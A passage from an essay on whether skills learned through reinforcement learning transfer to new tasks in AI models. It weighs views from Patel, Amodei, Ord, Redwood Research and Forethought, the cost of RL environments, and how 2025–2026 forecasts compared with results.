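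### What do the labs' own purchases show?

Patel (2025) notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that labs pay a supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, building these environments is pointless, and if they won't, human-like AI isn't close.

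This leaves out the possibility that the practice produces the ability to learn on the job, as Amodei believes. In the cost model, even a lab on course for escape velocity would spend heavily at the start. With an *a* of 1.5, the first ten tasks account for about three-quarters of the cost of all 10,000. The purchases would be evidence against escape velocity if labs still needed as many environments for their thousandth kind of work as for their tenth.

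Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers, it is cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than separately for every user. But he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. His example comes from a dinner with a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worth building a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and for every other small task.

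The macrophage example shows why it matters whether savings keep growing or level off. If learning to recognise macrophages from scratch takes 10,000 labelled dots, savings of 90 percent would still leave the biologist with 1,000 to label. Savings of 99.9 percent would leave ten, which she could point out as she would to a new assistant.

Another reply is that labs only need enough environments to build an AI researcher, which can then find better ways for AI to learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends the idea by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go by training a separate network for each, even though a network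 trained on chess can't play Go well. A better learning method that AI finds by working on digital tasks might therefore also work for nursing or accounting.

In the model, such a discovery would lower *c* and could leave *a* unchanged. If an AI could learn a job from scratch with no more data than a person needs, weak transfer would hardly matter. The labs would have to automate AI research first, and Forethought thinks that limited generalisation from RL may force them to build data for most parts of that work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives early evidence that they haven't yet automated AI research.

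Patel's later essay adds that a task needs to be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task in identical simulations, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why computer use has improved more slowly than programming. Labs can avoid being blocked by building copies of websites, and AI will increasingly do that work. But nobody can copy an election or a court case and run it a thousand times, so an agent has to rely on transfer or learn from very few real attempts. Patel now writes that it is an "open empirical question" whether RL generalises that far.

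### From graded work to ungraded work

Amodei told Patel he was 90 percent confident that AI would match "a country of geniuses" within ten years. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Patel replied that if models really generalised, it shouldn't matter so much whether a grader could check the work. Amodei answered that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from work that can be checked to work that can't, but he gave no figures.

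Two commenters on *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, offered guesses about transfer that were not based on measurements. One guessed that less than 10 percent of the improvement on checkable tasks carries over to less checkable ones, where 100 percent would mean equal improvement on both. The other guessed that for closely related tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer, practice on the first improves performance on the second a third to a tenth as much as direct practice does.

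In Yin and colleagues' experiment, maths training improved a small model's conversation about 45 percent as much as conversation training did. This doesn't refute the guess of 10 percent, because the model started out so bad at conversation that almost any training would have helped. The spillover would probably be much smaller for a model that already talks well.

Another commenter suggested that RL may teach a model habits that carry over to other tasks, such as writing notes that won't confuse it later, reading the documentation before writing code, and testing the code afterwards. The commenter expected these habits to help quite generally, but thought the largest gains would come from specific knowledge, such as where in a program to put a function. If so, the amount of training saved on each new task would jump early and then level off.

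Labs can also train on work that is hard to grade. In *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), the start-up Paper Instruments used RL on tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, where the product might be a memo or a chronology for a lawsuit. The trained model scored an average of 4.1 points higher than the open model it started from across six knowledge-work benchmarks. On the company's own test, it came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

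This reduces the need for spillover, but it supports Millidge's picture of skill-by-skill training. Paper Instruments holds that open-ended work needs a reward designed for each task. Designing those rewards doesn't take less work just because the model has learned something.

### The price of more RL

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate Patel quotes, doubts that labs can afford much more RL. He used charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On competition maths, having the model reason for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more RL raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more RL.

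Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more thinking helps about as much as 100 times more pretraining, which was roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again, from three to six, gives a million times more RL for one such step. The first million-fold increase was affordable because RL had started as a tiny part of training, and Ord thinks it at most doubled the total cost. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which no lab could pay for.

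Ord's estimate concerns how fast a model improves at maths with more RL on the same kind of problem, so it bears on *c* and says little about *a*. It also assumes that labs keep training in the same way. Clay and colleagues' model, for example, improved far more with partial credit for each step than with a pass-or-fail reward. Better tasks and rewards can thus do some of what Ord's calculation leaves to computing power. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, still credited increases in RL with the major gains of the preceding months. (This Patel is Dylan, an industry analyst.)

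Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that progress is unlikely to jump suddenly when labs replace their mediocre environments with good ones, though others have predicted this. Better environments had probably already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend includes their effect. A steady trend is made up of many advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones. Redwood Research also saw no reason to expect a critical point at which AI suddenly starts building its own environments, because models would help people build mediocre ones long before they could build good ones alone.

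A steady trend is weak evidence about transfer, however, because labs have been rapidly increasing their spending throughout. If spending doubles every year and abilities improve at a constant rate, each new skill could be getting cheaper to train, or labs could be paying to train more skills.

### How the forecasts have done

Progress since then has been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, also scored his own forecasts:

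| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

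The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although the result still awaits formal validation, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

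The forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The median missed badly only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82. Most of the underestimation in maths is therefore in the forecasts for 2026.

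This record counts against expecting slow progress because of weak transfer or the cost of RL. Ord concluded in October 2025 that timelines should lengthen, but so far they haven't needed to. The record is better for Redwood Research. Todd says that progress stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024 and that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. But the acceleration of 2026 coincided with much better text prediction, which RL environments don't affect, so it is weak evidence that good environments produced a jump.

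The results are much weaker evidence about *a*. The largest misses were in maths and programming, where labs have the most practice tasks and the easiest grading. A lab would do well in those subjects whether it was on a plateau or at escape velocity. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect play in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing so far to the "GPT-3 moment" that Barnett and colleagues predicted, unless OpenAI had trained it on similar games.

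Broader transfer might show up in the economy as a whole, but Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment yet, which is what he and most forecasters had expected. Amodei attributes such delays to the time firms need for legal checks, security permissions and changes to old software. Patel calls this explanation "cope", arguing that an AI as capable as a person should be easier to take on than a new employee. The $100 billion in revenue is about 0.2 percent of the $50 trillion or more that Patel says the world pays in wages. Either slow adoption or limited ability could explain so small a share, and revenue is growing so fast that the figure will soon be out of date.

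People who work on these models still interpret the evidence differently. In September 2026, Forethought wrote that generalisation from RL still seemed fairly limited. Three days later, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge said that researchers already see generalisation from RL in practice. When asked what could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036, Millidge said that models might excel in every environment people build but not outside them, but thought this unlikely. This view is more optimistic than the previous year's essay. The two statements are compatible, since generalisation can exist and still be too weak for escape velocity.

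In the same discussion, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that people are amazed by each new model, but after a month or so they notice weaknesses in its judgement that limit what they can do with it. The next model fixes some of those weaknesses. Schulman couldn't say how many more times this cycle would repeat.

### Automation on a plateau

If transfer levels off, labs can still automate a lot of work by buying more training tasks. Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that a lab could buy a million environments at $1,000 each, where an "environment" can be a single task. Suppose an AI needs 600,000 tasks to learn an occupation, as many as DeepSeek-R1's maths problems, and there are 1,000 occupations to learn. Without any transfer, the tasks would cost $600 billion. If transfer reduced that by 90 percent and no further, they would cost $60 billion, less than OpenAI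 and Anthropic now take in per year.

The number of tasks per occupation is a guess, and this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Professional tasks take hours, not five minutes, and a good one may cost $10,000. Redwood Research estimates that training on them adds $10 to $1,000 per task. But the total would be much lower if AI learned to write good tasks for about a dollar each, which is what Song and colleagues' simple environments cost.

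Labs could also record people at work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse, because their staff's knowledge is often their advantage over competitors. Forethought expects many to accept a deal in which the resulting AI works only for them, though employees may not cooperate in training AI to replace them.

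An AI that can do an occupation's typical tasks may still not be able to do the job. One participant in the forum discussion of Millidge's essay expected that by 2030 AI would complete half of all tasks that take a person one to three years, but doubted that it would replace managers or perhaps even most ordinary workers. On this view, a project also requires someone to notice what needs doing and fit the pieces together, and a lab would have to train those skills separately if they don't transfer.

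The biologist's macrophages would remain a problem too, along with the other local details that no lab will build an environment for. Patel proposes that models learn from the work they do for customers. After a week's work that a customer approves of, training would transfer what the model had learned into its weights. The model would then be a little better at neighbouring tasks, where it could do useful work and learn again. A chain of near transfers could in time take it a long way from its original training. Current methods update the weights too inefficiently for this to work with one customer's data, but Patel expects early versions by the end of 2027.

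State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that would test this idea. It predicts that within a year, some agent will spend a month working for customers and then fail at unfamiliar tasks only half as often as before, even though it still runs on the same model.
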